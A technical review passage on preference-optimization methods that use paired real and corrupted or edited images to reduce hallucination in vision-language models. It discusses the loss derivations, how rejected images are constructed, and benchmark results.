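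POVID does not let the model write a whole answer freely from the noisy image. At each position, it supplies the correct answer's preceding words and takes the most probable next token. The rejected text therefore stays close to the correct one and differs mainly where the noise changed the prediction. The procedure runs throughout the second stage of training, so the rejected answers follow the model's current mistakes. The loss is

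$$L_{\text{POVID}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\alpha \log \rho(y_w \mid m) - \beta_1 \log \rho(y_{\text{edit}} \mid m) - \beta_2 \log \rho(y_{\text{noise}} \mid m')\Big)$$

Here $y_{\text{edit}}$ is GPT-4V's altered answer, $y_{\text{noise}}$ is the text drawn from the noisy image, and $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weight of each term. The last term includes the noisy image $m'$, but the answer changes along with the image, so this term does not form an image pair. The loss lowers the probability of "fork" given the noisy picture, but it never compares the probability of "plate" with and without a clear view of the plate.

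Bootstrapped Preference Optimization, which Pi, Han and colleagues published a month after POVID, uses a similar method. They distort images to get answers that reflect the model's prior, and use a language model to insert common errors into correct answers. They then train on these answers as response pairs.

These rejected answers are well chosen, since they contain the mistakes that the model's prior produces. But the language prior no longer cancels, because each comparison uses two different texts. A model can lower the loss by making "fork" less likely after "knife" in general, even for pictures that contain a fork.

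## How corrupted and mismatched inputs are made

When the answer stays the same, the model can learn only from the difference between the two images. Wang and colleagues say the rejected image should fit the answer less well than the original does, but resemble the original enough that the model must use fine details to tell them apart. An image that meets both requirements is a hard negative, a rejected example that differs from the chosen one only in the detail that matters. Hard negatives are difficult to make because an image that closely resembles the original often still supports the answer.

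### Unrelated images, noise and blur

The simplest rejected image is another picture from the training data. If the answer describes a cup and a plate on a kitchen table and the rejected picture shows a ski slope, the model can tell the two pictures apart by the type of scene alone. It can lower the answer's probability for the rejected picture by making kitchen words less likely for ski slopes, without learning to check the table for a cup. The rejected label is still usually right, since a long description of one picture is almost never true of another. Short answers are riskier, because "yes" or "two" may be correct for both pictures.

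Jiang and colleagues make their rejected images by adding noise, which alters pixels at random. Light noise hides small details but leaves the layout intact, while heavy noise leaves very little visible. The training is meant to teach the model to notice when something the answer mentions, such as a cup, is no longer visible. But the model may learn to detect the noise instead, since it covers the whole image, including areas the answer doesn't mention, and is much easier to detect than a missing cup. S-VCO uses intact images to avoid this shortcut.

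Luo and colleagues use Gaussian blur, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and pixelation, which replaces small blocks with a single colour. Both remove fine detail before large shapes. A blur that makes a street sign unreadable may leave the ring-shaped football recognisable, so the same setting can remove the evidence needed for one question but not for another. A model can also identify the rejected image by its lack of sharp edges.

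When Luo and colleagues degraded the pictures in ViLP, accuracy on the unusual ones fell quickly as the damage increased, while accuracy on the conventional ones stayed around 50%. GPT-4o did worse on degraded conventional pictures than with no picture at all, even though it could guess most of those answers from the question. A badly blurred picture can therefore make a model less likely to give an answer it would have guessed without a picture, perhaps because the model describes the blur or declines to answer. The PMI between the answer and the blurred picture can then fall below zero, which widens the gap even if the model uses the original picture no better.

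Image-DPO combines blur and pixelation with content edits to make rejected images. The model being trained also picks an image generator or editor and writes instructions for it to make new chosen images. Because many chosen images are then synthetic too, a synthetic look does not identify the rejected image, although blur still does.

### Crops

Cropping keeps part of the image and discards the rest. The part it keeps has no added noise or blur, so training is more likely to teach the model to detect which objects in the answer are missing from the image. Some signs of cropping remain, such as objects cut off at the edge. Objects also look unusually large and coarse after the model's software enlarges the crop to the standard input size.

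Wang and colleagues trained Bunny with MDPO using four kinds of rejected image. One, the MoCo v2 recipe, comes from image recognition research, where random crops, colour changes and blurs produce altered copies that should still count as the same picture. The last row of the table repeats the earlier result for MDPO without the image pair.

| Rejected image | MMHal-Bench score (0–6) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench: answers with a false object | Object HalBench: share of mentioned objects that are false |
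|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random other image | 2.81 | 46% | 40.7% | 6.6% |
| MoCo v2 alterations | 2.82 | 44% | 32.3% | 5.9% |
| Crop, 20–50% | 2.92 | 42% | 33.7% | 5.4% |
| Crop, 0–20% | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% | 4.6% |
| No image pair | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% | 7.1% |

With unrelated images, about 40% of Object HalBench answers contained a false object, the same as with no image pair. The best crops lowered this to 27%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance with 300 answers. Unrelated images did improve the MMHal-Bench score, so comparing very different pictures has some use, but it seems to teach the model little about which objects are present. The two crop ranges differ less, by about 20 answers on Object HalBench and hardly at all on MMHal-Bench.

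Wang and colleagues attribute the ranking to differences in difficulty. They consider random images too easy to identify, and suspect that the MoCo v2 alterations do not always make a picture clearly worse.

The crop percentages are ambiguous. The paper describes "randomly cropping less than 20%" of the original, which could mean that the crop keeps less than a fifth of the image or removes less than a fifth. The comment that these crops contain too little visual information suggests that they keep less than a fifth. So does the complaint about MoCo v2, since trimming a thin strip from the border would rarely make a picture clearly worse either. But the paper also describes the images as having parts erased, which sounds more like a small removal. Anyone copying the method needs to know which is right, because the harsher crop worked best if the percentage is the amount kept, but the milder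 one did if it is the amount removed. In the second case, most of the rejected images would still have supported the answer.

### Lookalikes and generated scenes

A retrieved lookalike is a real photograph chosen for its similarity to the original, such as another kitchen with a table. It has no grain, blur or synthetic style, but a search is very unlikely to find a kitchen that differs in only one object. The second kitchen will have different cupboards, lighting and camera angle, and the model can use any of these to tell the pictures apart. Its table may also hold a cup and a plate, which would make the answer true of both pictures.

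A text-to-image generator offers more control over the content. Researchers write a caption that contradicts the answer, such as one that mentions a vase instead of a cup, and generate a picture from it. Deng and colleagues point out that a caption cannot list every background detail, so the generator fills in the rest and produces a new scene. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that separates their training examples, which is probably style if every original is a photograph and every rejected image is generated.

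Some collections hold more of the scene constant. Wu and colleagues use two of them, CounterCurate and FineCops-Ref, whose paired pictures differ in an object, an attribute such as colour, a count, or the relative positions of two objects. Most of these changes require an image generator or editor. Position is an exception, because flipping a photograph swaps left and right without making it look synthetic.

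Generators do not always make the requested change, so Wu and colleagues filter the pairs with two image models. They discard a pair if its images are too similar as measured by DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, because the change may be trivial or absent. They also discard it if the images differ too much in overall content as measured by SigLIP, which was trained on images with captions. Just over 11,000 pairs remain, and GPT-4o turns their captions into questions and answers. S-VCO improved the newer LLaVA model's average by 8.6% with this data and by 6.8% with the same number of unprocessed pairs. Because the unprocessed pairs were neither filtered nor rewritten, the comparison doesn't show how much each step contributed.

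The benefit of better image pairs is also hard to separate from that of better text. On the same model, switching from ordinary preference data and crops to the matched pairs raised MDPO's average gain from 1.9% to 4.7%. But ordinary DPO, which has no rejected images, went from a 0.1% loss to the same 4.7% gain, so the more closely matched answers could explain all of MDPO's improvement. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, MDPO did slightly worse with the matched pairs than with the ordinary data.

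### Editing one fact

The rejected image that most resembles the original is the same photograph with one fact changed. Deng and colleagues built a set of such images for their method, In-Context Visual Contrastive Optimization (IC-VCO), which gives the model both images at once during training. They started with about 21,400 examples, each with an image, a question, a correct answer and a rejected answer, and processed them in four steps.

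1. QwenVL-Plus, a vision-language model, plans the edit. If the rejected answer contains a specific false detail, the plan is to make that detail true. For example, if the correct answer describes a red bus and the rejected one a blue bus, the instruction is to turn the bus blue. If the rejected answer offers nothing suitable, the instruction contradicts a detail in the correct answer instead. It must leave the style, background and overall structure alone.
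2. The same model rewrites the correct answer to describe the planned image, changing as few words as possible, so "red" becomes "blue". The original rejected answer is unsuitable for this because it may contain other errors or have nothing to do with the edit. The pipeline records which words changed, so that training can concentrate on them.
3. Qwen-Image-Edit, an image editor, carries out the instruction. The pipeline pads the photograph with white margins to make it square, then removes them afterwards, which keeps the unedited areas aligned with the original. Each edit takes about 14 seconds on one NVIDIA H20 processor, or roughly 83 hours for the whole set.
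4. QwenVL-Plus checks the result. The pipeline discards failed edits and pictures with unintended changes, and corrects small errors in the rewritten answer.

About 91% of the examples remained, leaving 19,453 pairs. About 55% of the edits change an attribute, 41% change whether an object is present, and only 4% change a relation between objects. Few pairs therefore cover questions such as which object is behind another.

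Deng and colleagues used CLIP, a model that represents similar images as nearby vectors, to measure how close the edited images are to the originals. The average similarity was 94.72 out of 100, compared with 72.88 for images that a generator had produced for the same source collection. The edits therefore preserve much more of the scene, but a high score does not show that they worked, since a failed edit that changed nothing would score 100.

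The edited pairs were also harder to learn from. During training, the model's implicit reward ranked the chosen side above the rejected one less often with edited images than with generated ones. Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that the edited images are hard negatives. Mislabelled pairs would also make correct rankings less frequent, but every method they tested had a better average benchmark score with the edited data, which suggests that most of the added difficulty was useful.

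The main remaining shortcut is the trace an edit can leave, such as an odd edge or an unusually smooth patch, because only one image in each pair is edited. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that editing artefacts and checking errors may remain. Like S-VCO, their method also trains on each pair in reverse, which guards against this shortcut.

### Scenes that suggest a missing object

In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) choose edits by the mistakes those edits cause a model to make. They remove an object from a scene that strongly suggests it, such as the sink from a bathroom or the train from a railway. If the model still mentions the object, it is relying on its language prior rather than what the image shows.

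The object detector GroundingDINO first detects objects of the 80 kinds labelled in MSCOCO. The pipeline masks all the objects of one kind, then repeats the detection and masking until the detector finds no more of them. The vision-language model then describes the masked picture ten times. Yang and colleagues keep the picture if at least five descriptions mention the masked object, which excludes pictures where the model makes this mistake only occasionally.

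Their main method gives the model a masked picture and compares two continuations of the same description, both written by the model. It does not use these pictures as rejected images. One continuation mentions an object that the detector cannot find in the picture, and the other mentions only objects that it can find. Because both continuations come with the same picture, the model cannot use the mask to tell which one is preferred. But this is still a response pair, so a model can also lower the loss by changing its language prior.

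After this training, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench answers with a false object fell from 52.7% to 4.0%. Yang and colleagues also tested the model on about 800 masked pictures that had misled several models. The model mentioned the missing object in 68.6% of descriptions before training and 18.8% afterwards, compared with 53.2% for a version trained with MDPO. This second test favours their method because they made the test pictures in the same way as the training pictures, though from different photographs.

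With thorough masking, the trained model named a false object in 4.0% of its Object HalBench answers, compared with 9.2% when the pipeline masked each object only once. If part of a train remains visible, the detector may still find it and label a sentence about the train as correct. A middle setting for the detector's confidence threshold worked better than a low one, which let in wrong labels, or a high one, which left fewer and less varied pictures.

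### When the rejected image still shows the answer

An image pair is a false negative if the answer is also correct for the rejected image. The loss still makes the answer less likely with that image, so it penalizes the model for recognizing the content correctly. For example, if the question asks about the colour of a bus, a crop may leave the bus in the image, or a blur may be too light to hide its colour.

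Long answers are often partial false negatives, because some of what they say is still true of the rejected image. Suppose the answer is "a kitchen with a stove, a fridge and a sink", and the rejected image is the same kitchen with the sink masked. Only "sink" has become false. But the log-probability of the answer is a sum over its words, so the loss falls just as much if "stove" becomes less likely with the masked image. The stove looks the same in both images, so the model can only make "stove" less likely by reacting to something else, most likely the mask. False negatives therefore encourage the model to use artefacts as a shortcut.

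An edit that adds an object can leave the original answer incomplete but not false, as when the answer lists a cup and a plate and the edit adds a vase. Deng and colleagues instruct their planner to create a contradiction, but their final checks cover only whether the edit succeeded and whether the new answer fits the edited picture. An old answer that is still true could therefore get through. Checking the old answer against the edited picture would catch such cases.

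Yang and colleagues found signs of this drawback when they used their masked pictures as rejected images after all. They paired the masked pictures with the unmasked originals and added the pairs to the training data of SENTINEL, an earlier method that trains on response pairs differing in one sentence. The share of descriptions that mentioned a missing object fell from 38.8% to 8.6%, and the share of Object HalBench answers with a false object fell from 5.5% to 1.5%. But scores on four general tests of visual question answering also fell, by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

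Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to false negatives. They argue that penalizing details that are still visible makes the model cautious, so it writes shorter descriptions and avoids fine detail. They also say the training erodes background knowledge the model needs when a picture is unclear. The declines are small, and accuracy scores alone cannot confirm either explanation. Bunny's loss of coverage after MDPO training is more direct evidence of caution.

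Reading tests may show a similar effect. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 46.4% on TextVQA, a test of questions about writing in photographs. Ordinary DPO raised the score to 49.2%, while MDPO on the same preference data lowered it to 41.7%. The crops MDPO uses could be responsible, since a crop that keeps a shop sign still supports the correct reading. With matched image pairs instead of crops, MDPO left the score at 46.4%. However, the newer LLaVA model's score did not drop with crops, so the problem may depend on the model.

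Stronger corruption reduces the number of false negatives, but it also makes the rejected image easier to spot. A more promising approach is to compare only the words that the edit made false. This requires a record of the changed words, like the one Deng and colleagues keep. If an edit removes only the sink, for example, the loss does not penalise the word "stove".

### Degraded views that should keep the same answer

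Light noise often leaves the answer visible in a picture, so a robust model should still give it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) build training pairs on this principle in *P2-DPO*. They designed the method to address their observations that models sometimes attend to the right part of a picture but still answer wrongly, and that slight noise can change a correct answer into a wrong one. The model writes all the answers itself, from differently altered views of the same picture.

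For the first failure, the pipeline finds the region the model focuses on by using the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image influences the answer. It then makes two views. One adds an enlarged crop of the region to the original picture, and the other partly erases the region. The answer from the view with the crop becomes the preferred one, and the answer from the erased view becomes the rejected one. Training compares the two answers with the original picture as input.

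For the second failure, the model generates the rejected answer from a noisy copy of the image. It generates the preferred answer from the clean image using contrastive decoding, which chooses each word by comparing the model's predictions for the two versions. The model is then trained to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one when given the noisy image. POVID also uses noise to produce wrong answers, but it trains the correct answer with the clean image.

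This is nearly the reverse of using an image pair with a noisy rejected image, which trains the model to give the correct answer a lower probability when the image is noisy. Zhang and colleagues train it to keep preferring the correct answer despite the noise. The right approach depends on whether the evidence is still visible. If the noise has hidden the cup, the model should become less confident that there is one, but if the cup is still recognisable, it should not.

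Zhang and colleagues include one comparison across images, an additional loss that makes the preferred answer more likely with the enhanced view than with the erased one. The erasure covers the region the model used for its answer, so it is more likely than a random crop to remove relevant evidence.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average F1 score on POPE from 85.1 to 87.4. The score was 85.3 without the noise pairs and 85.8 without the attention-based pairs, so neither kind produces the full gain alone. Removing the additional loss gave 86.2. When they added moderate noise to the test pictures, the trained model scored more than four points higher than the original, though every model they tested did worse under heavy noise.

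They also report that the trained model sometimes answers correctly when people can barely make out the picture. They consider this robustness, but the model might be guessing from its prior. POPE cannot fully separate these two explanations, because some of the objects in its questions are common enough to guess.

False negatives can also occur in the text. A model shown a slightly damaged picture may still answer correctly, and training would then reject a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues filter out answers that read badly and pairs whose probabilities differ by too little or too much, but these filters do not check whether the rejected answer is wrong.

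### Other kinds of evidence

The image-pair loss could in principle work with any input that can be changed while the answer stays fixed. Wang and colleagues suggest using it with videos, sets of images, and prompts with worked examples, but tested only single images. For sets of images, MIA-DPO adds unrelated pictures as distractors and trains the model to ignore them. Deng and colleagues had a vision-language model examine 100 of its training examples and found that only 21 would also work in reverse, with the rejected answer being correct for another picture.

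The equivalent for text would be to remove a passage that supports the answer. Ko and colleagues found that removing a helpful caption barely affects a DPO-trained model's preferences, which suggests that such pairs could be useful. For video, the rejected input could have shuffled or missing frames, and for sound, a muted or swapped soundtrack. False negatives would still be a risk, because shuffled frames support any answer that doesn't depend on the order of events, and removing a passage has little effect if another states the same fact.

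## Where the loss goes wrong and how it is repaired

### When the correct answer becomes less likely

Even with a well-made rejected image, the image-pair loss can fall while a model becomes less likely to give the correct answer. In the earlier example, the reference model's log-probabilities for that answer were −12 with the real image and −13 with the corrupted one. A model with log-probabilities of −14 and −20 has the same margin (0.5) and loss (0.474) as a model with −10 and −16, but the first model is only about one-seventh as likely to give the correct answer with the real image as it was before training.

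The image-pair loss inherits this fault from DPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that multiplying the probabilities of both answers by the same number leaves the DPO loss unchanged. In practice, both probabilities often fall. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) reports that DPO tends to drive them towards zero. Wang and colleagues often saw the chosen answer become less likely when they trained vision-language models.

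One cause is that a log-probability cannot rise above zero but can fall without limit. In the example, the answer's log-probability with the real image can rise by at most 12, which adds 1.2 to the margin when $\beta = 0.1$. A Bradley-Terry probability of 90% needs a margin of about 2.2, or 22 units of log-probability. At least 10 of those units must come from making the answer less likely with the corrupted image. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly argues that, for response pairs, the objective is at its optimum once the rejected answer's probability reaches zero, whatever the probability of the chosen answer.

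In an image pair, the two probabilities belong to different inputs, so lowering one does not directly lower the other. But the same network weights produce both, so if the images are nearly identical, an update that makes "torus" less likely with one will probably make it less likely with the other. Hard negatives may therefore worsen this fault even though they remove shortcuts.

### What the anchor does

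MDPO's anchor term corrects the imbalance by only pushing up the answer's log-probability with the real image. Each loss pushes on a log-probability with a strength of $\beta$ times one minus the value of $\sigma$ in that loss. For the model at −14 and −20, the image-pair loss pushes the answer up with the real image and down with the corrupted one, both with strength $0.378\beta$. The anchor adds an upward push of $0.550\beta$ with the real image, so the total upward push is about two and a half times the downward one. The anchor weakens only gradually as the answer's log-probability rises, and its strength is still $0.450\beta$ for the model at −10 and −16.

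Wang and colleagues also tried anchors that push downwards. Adding one for the rejected answer made little difference. Adding another for the correct answer with the corrupted image raised the share of Bunny's Object HalBench answers that contained a false object to 34.7%, from 27.0% for the default version. This fits the idea that the image-pair loss already pushes down hard enough.

The anchor made a large difference in IC-VCO, the method for which Deng and colleagues built their edited images. They trained LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B and averaged its scores on five benchmarks of hallucination and visual perception. The average was 59.14 for the original model, 63.35 after IC-VCO and 61.15 after IC-VCO without its anchors, so removing the anchors eliminated more than half of the gain. Removing any other component they tested lowered the average by at most 0.66 points.

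Removing the anchors lowered some scores but not others. Accuracy on AMBER's attribute questions fell from 82.2% to 77.8%, and the score on BLINK, a test of basic visual perception, fell from 49.4 to 46.6. HallusionBench scores barely changed, and accuracy on AMBER's relation questions rose from 70.5% to 73.6%.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, tested an anchor in their method, SymMPO. Removing it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 42.7% to 59.4%, a difference of 16 out of 96 questions. The untrained model's rate was 56.2%. Without the anchor, the share of Object HalBench answers with a false object rose by only two points, and the score on MMStar, a general test, improved from 34.8 to 36.2. The anchor seems to reduce hallucination, but it may also reduce general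 performance.

Another way to limit the decline is to stop training on a pair once its gap is wide enough. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, do this in a modified version of their loss. For an image pair it is

$$L = \max\left(0,\ \gamma - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m', q)}{|y_w|}\right)$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\gamma$ is a target gap per token. If the answer in the example has ten tokens, log-probabilities of −14 and −20 give a gap of 0.6 per token. With a target of 0.5, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. This removes the incentive to keep lowering the answer's probability with the corrupted image. But it does not undo a decline that has already happened with the real one, since the loss still depends only on a difference.

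### The term that does not cancel

The second fault concerns the derivation: the partition functions of two different images, $Z(m,q)$ and $Z(m',q)$, do not cancel. With both of them kept in, the Bradley-Terry probability in favour of the real image is $\sigma(u + c)$, with

$$u = \beta\big[\log \rho(y \mid m) - \log \rho(y \mid m')\big], \qquad c = \beta \log \frac{Z(m,q)}{Z(m',q)}$$

The image-pair loss keeps $u$ and drops $c$. Liu and colleagues objected to this omission in 2025. Deng and colleagues repeated the objection a year later, arguing that $c$ shifts the decision boundary by a different, uncontrolled amount for every training example. Many methods still omit $c$, including the original PEA-DPO loss.

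The partition function for an image is large when the reference model often gives high-reward answers for that image. Suppose an answer that suits the picture earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. If the reference model gives a suitable answer 80% of the time with the real image and 4% of the time with the corrupted one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the first partition function is about 20 times the second, and $c$ is 0.3. In the worked example, $u$ is 0.5, so the image-pair loss uses a preference probability of 0.62. Including the offset $c$ raises the probability to 0.69 and lowers the loss from 0.474 to 0.371.

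These rewards and percentages are invented. Measuring the real offset would require summing over every possible answer and deciding which answers suit a corrupted picture. The training data do not supply that decision. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains that when each prompt has only one answer, the partition function does not cancel and a model has to learn it explicitly. Image pairs raise a similar problem because each image comes with only one answer.

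### Does the missing term matter?

The critics' own mathematics provides one reply. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat $c$ as a constant, because training changes neither the reference model nor the underlying reward. The gradients with and without the term are then

$$-\sigma(-(u+c))\,\nabla u \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\sigma(-u)\,\nabla u$$

For any single pair, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in weight. In the example, the weight is 0.310 with the offset and 0.378 without it, so the usual loss gives this pair about a fifth more influence than the full formula does. Neither version has a finite margin at which training should stop, because the label always favours the real image, but the offset changes how soon a pair loses influence.

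The weights can still affect the result because training sums the gradients of many pairs, and overweighting some pairs can change the direction of the sum. Liu and colleagues argue that using zero for every pair prevents the loss from adapting to how much the two images differ. The harm depends on the size of the offsets. An offset of 2 would cut the weight in the example to 0.076, a fifth of the usual value.

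Deng and colleagues do not treat the term as fixed. They point out that DPO has no separate reward, so the partition function changes with the model. But this also suggests a second reply. If the reward is simply the implicit reward, $\beta \log \rho(y \mid m)$, then

$$Z(m,q) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)} = 1$$

for every image, and nothing is left over. The difficulty then becomes an assumption. In a response pair, adding a bonus to the reward of every answer for a given image makes no difference. In an image pair it does, and the usual loss assumes a bonus of zero. The loss is therefore a valid way to rank two images by how much more likely an answer has become, but it does not follow from the same premises as DPO.

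Luo and colleagues defend Image-DPO with the upper bound mentioned earlier, but their proof establishes something narrower than their proposition. It starts from the preference loss with both partition functions, $-\log \sigma(u+c)$. Because the function $-\log \sigma$ is convex, its value halfway between two numbers is at most the average of its values at those numbers:

$$-\log \sigma(u+c) \;\le\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(2u) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(2c)$$

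The first term on the right is half an image-pair loss with $\beta$ doubled. If the second term is constant, lowering the image-pair loss lowers the bound. In the example, the bound is 0.375, close to the exact loss of 0.371. But the proposition in the main text omits both the factor of one half and the second term. Without them, the inequality fails in this example, because the image-pair loss with doubled $\beta$ is only 0.313, which is below the exact loss. The full bound is also less useful later in training, because the exact loss approaches zero as the margin grows, while the bound never falls below 0.219.

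The main formula and the last line of the proof both omit the logarithms, but the line before the last includes them, so the proof supports the version with logarithms. Suppose the scaling factor is 0.1, and one model gives the preferred and rejected examples log-probabilities of −10 and −16, while another gives them −14 and −20. With the logarithms, both models have a margin of 0.5. Without them, the margins are 0.73 and 0.01.

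### Losses in which the term cancels

SymMPO removes the mismatch by comparing two answers to the same image, and then doing the same for a second image. Liu and colleagues choose as the second image, $m'$, the picture in their data that CLIP rates as most similar to the first, and they generate a suitable answer $y'$ for it. The main loss is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[\log \rho(y \mid m) - \log \rho(y' \mid m)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta[\log \rho(y' \mid m') - \log \rho(y \mid m')]\big)$$

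Each bracket contains only one image, so its partition function cancels. The loss still limits learning from the text alone, because a change that makes $y$ more likely than $y'$ regardless of the image widens the first margin and narrows the second by the same amount.

The full SymMPO objective adds ordinary DPO on a separate response pair, an anchor for the suitable answer to each image, and a small penalty on the squared difference between the two margins. The penalty reflects the expectation that similar images produce similar margins. When Liu and colleagues removed $L_{\text{pair}}$, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 42.7% to 50.0%, but the share of Object HalBench answers with a false object fell from 19.5% to 18.1%. These differences are too small to establish how much the symmetric comparison contributes.

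SymMPO is closely related to a two-way image-pair loss. Its two margins add up to the same four log-ratios as comparing $y$ across the two images and comparing $y'$ across them in reverse, but the terms are grouped differently. In the two-way image-pair loss, the leftover term is $c$ in one comparison and $-c$ in the other, so its effects partly offset each other. If both margins are 0.5 and $c$ is 0.3, the correct weights are 0.310 and 0.450. Their average is 0.380, almost the same as the 0.378 that the usual loss gives to both. The objection is therefore weaker for methods that train each pair in both directions.

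IC-VCO puts the two images into one input, $M = [m, m']$. An instruction added to the question, such as "respond based on the first image", tells the model which picture to use. Writing $\hat{q}$ for the question with the instruction to use $m$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{multi}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid M, \hat{q})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid M, \hat{q})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid M, \hat{q})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid M, \hat{q})}\right)$$

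Both answers now have the same input, so the partition functions cancel. For the red bus and its blue copy, the model receives both pictures and learns to prefer "red" when the instruction refers to the original. In a second loss, the instruction refers to the edited picture and "blue" is the preferred answer. The images appear in random order so that the model doesn't learn to associate one position with the original.

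Users normally give the model one picture, so Deng and colleagues also train it on ordinary response pairs with a single image. To transfer what the model learns from seeing both pictures, a further term moves its single-image preference towards its two-image preference when the model ranks the answers correctly with two images and is more confident than with one. Removing the single-image training lowered the average score from 63.35 to 62.69, and removing the transfer term lowered it to 63.04.

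### Testing the mismatch

Deng and colleagues could not measure the leftover term directly, so they compared losses with and without it. With one image per input, a model trained on image pairs scored lower on average than one trained with ordinary DPO, by 1.97 points on generated images and 0.56 points on edited ones. They also reintroduced the mismatch in the two-image setting by comparing the same answer under two instructions, each pointing to a different picture, which lowered the score by a smaller amount.

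The results are consistent with the mismatch causing harm, but they do not isolate its effect. Ordinary DPO compares a right answer with a wrong one, while the image-pair loss compares one answer across two images. Benchmark questions usually require a choice between answers, which gives ordinary DPO an advantage unrelated to partition functions. The two-image test has the same problem because it also compares inputs instead of answers.

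The smaller difference with edited images also has two possible explanations. An edited image resembles the original more closely than a generated one does, so the two partition functions may be closer in value. Generated images also differ from the originals in style, and a model trained on image pairs can lower its loss by detecting the style. A model trained with ordinary DPO can't do this, because both answers come with the same image. A cleaner test would keep the image comparison and change only the offset, for example by adding an estimate of $c$ to the loss.

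Other results from the same study suggest that the mismatch is a minor problem in practice. Deng and colleagues compared MDPO, which has the mismatch, with a version of SymMPO, which does not, on two models and two sets of images. The average scores differed by less than 0.2 points in all four cases, and each method was ahead twice. The comparison is imperfect because MDPO includes an ordinary DPO term, which the researchers removed from SymMPO to avoid needing extra rejected answers. On edited images, IC-VCO without its anchors scored 61.15, compared with 62.02 for MDPO. For that model, having an anchor seems to have mattered more than removing the mismatch.

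### No target answer for a bad picture

The third fault appears when the picture is too poor to answer from. The image-pair loss makes the correct answer less likely with the corrupted image, but does not specify which answer should become more likely instead. Suppose a model is given a blurred picture of the ring-shaped football and assigns a probability of 0.20 to "torus", 0.60 to "sphere" and 0.20 to answering that the picture is unclear. Training then cuts "torus" to 0.04. If the other two answers keep their proportions, "sphere" rises to 0.72 and the "unclear" answer to only 0.24. The loss would be the same if all the freed probability went to the "unclear" answer.

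A similar problem affects response pairs. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, to which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the data contain only the preference for B over A, DPO has no term that keeps the probability of C from changing. The paper proposes keeping the total probability of A and B constant, so that any probability A loses goes to B. This remedy does not apply directly to image pairs, because they supply only one answer for the corrupted image.

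S-VCO, SymMPO and IC-VCO avoid the problem by giving the second image a correct answer of its own, but this works only when that image shows something definite. In tests by Liu and colleagues, SymMPO outperformed MDPO with cropped, noisy, generated and similar images, but not with entirely black ones. They suggest that a black image has no meaningful answer to train on.

The most direct repair would be to train the model to say that a black or badly blurred picture does not show the answer. Corrupted pictures would then have a target answer, which would give the offset $c$ a clearer meaning. However, the model might also start declining to answer questions about clear pictures, so the training data would need to include pictures that are damaged but still readable.

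### Comparing preferences under full and degraded context

C²-DPO specifies part of what should happen when evidence is missing. Ko and colleagues start from the idea that a model should prefer the correct answer more strongly when it has more relevant information. The full input $x$ consists of an image, a question and an accurate caption, and the degraded input $x'$ lacks one of them. For each input, the preference margin $\Delta(x)$ is the implicit reward of the correct answer minus that of the wrong answer. The contextual preference gain is the difference between the two margins:

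$$\text{CPG}(x, x') = \Delta(x) - \Delta(x')$$

If the margin is 1.0 with the caption and 0.4 without it, the gain is 0.6. A gain of zero means the caption has not strengthened the preference relative to the reference model. Each margin compares two answers to the same input, so its partition functions cancel.

The image-pair loss measures only one of the two terms in this quantity. If the degraded input lacks the image instead of the caption, the contextual preference gain equals the image-pair margin for the correct answer minus the margin for the wrong one. Suppose a clear picture makes a model more likely to name any shape, raising the log-probabilities of "torus" and "sphere" equally. The image-pair margin for "torus" grows, but the gain stays the same. Feng and colleagues derive a similar split for image pairs but train only on the correct-answer term, which they expect to have a more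 direct effect.

The C²-DPO loss has three terms:

$$L_{\text{C}^2\text{-DPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}}(x) - \lambda_c \log \sigma\big(\text{CPG}(x,x')\big) + \lambda_u L_{\text{DPO}}(x')$$

The first term is ordinary DPO with the full input, and the second increases the gain. The third, the guard, applies ordinary DPO to the degraded input. Without it, a model could reach a gain of 0.6 with a margin of 0.4 on the full input and −0.2 on the degraded one, by learning to favour the wrong answer when the caption is missing. The guard loss is 0.798 at a margin of −0.2 and 0.513 at a margin of 0.4. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the correct answer may remain the less probable of the two even when the margin is positive.

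Ko and colleagues compared several models and found a strong negative correlation between the gain and the rate of hallucination on both Object HalBench and AMBER. This correlation alone does not prove that raising the gain reduces hallucination, since a generally better model may both use captions more and hallucinate less. On 2,000 training examples, two variants of DPO showed the same near-zero gain as ordinary DPO.

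Their component tests address this more directly. The baseline is ordinary DPO on the same data, with the captions included.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B: Object HalBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B: AMBER | Qwen2-VL-2B: Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL-2B: AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.9% | 14.9% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Baseline and guard | 7.1% | 15.9% | 3.3% | 22.5% |
| Baseline and gain term | 5.9% | 15.0% | 3.5% | 18.6% |
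| All three terms | 4.8% | 13.8% | 1.6% | 16.1% |

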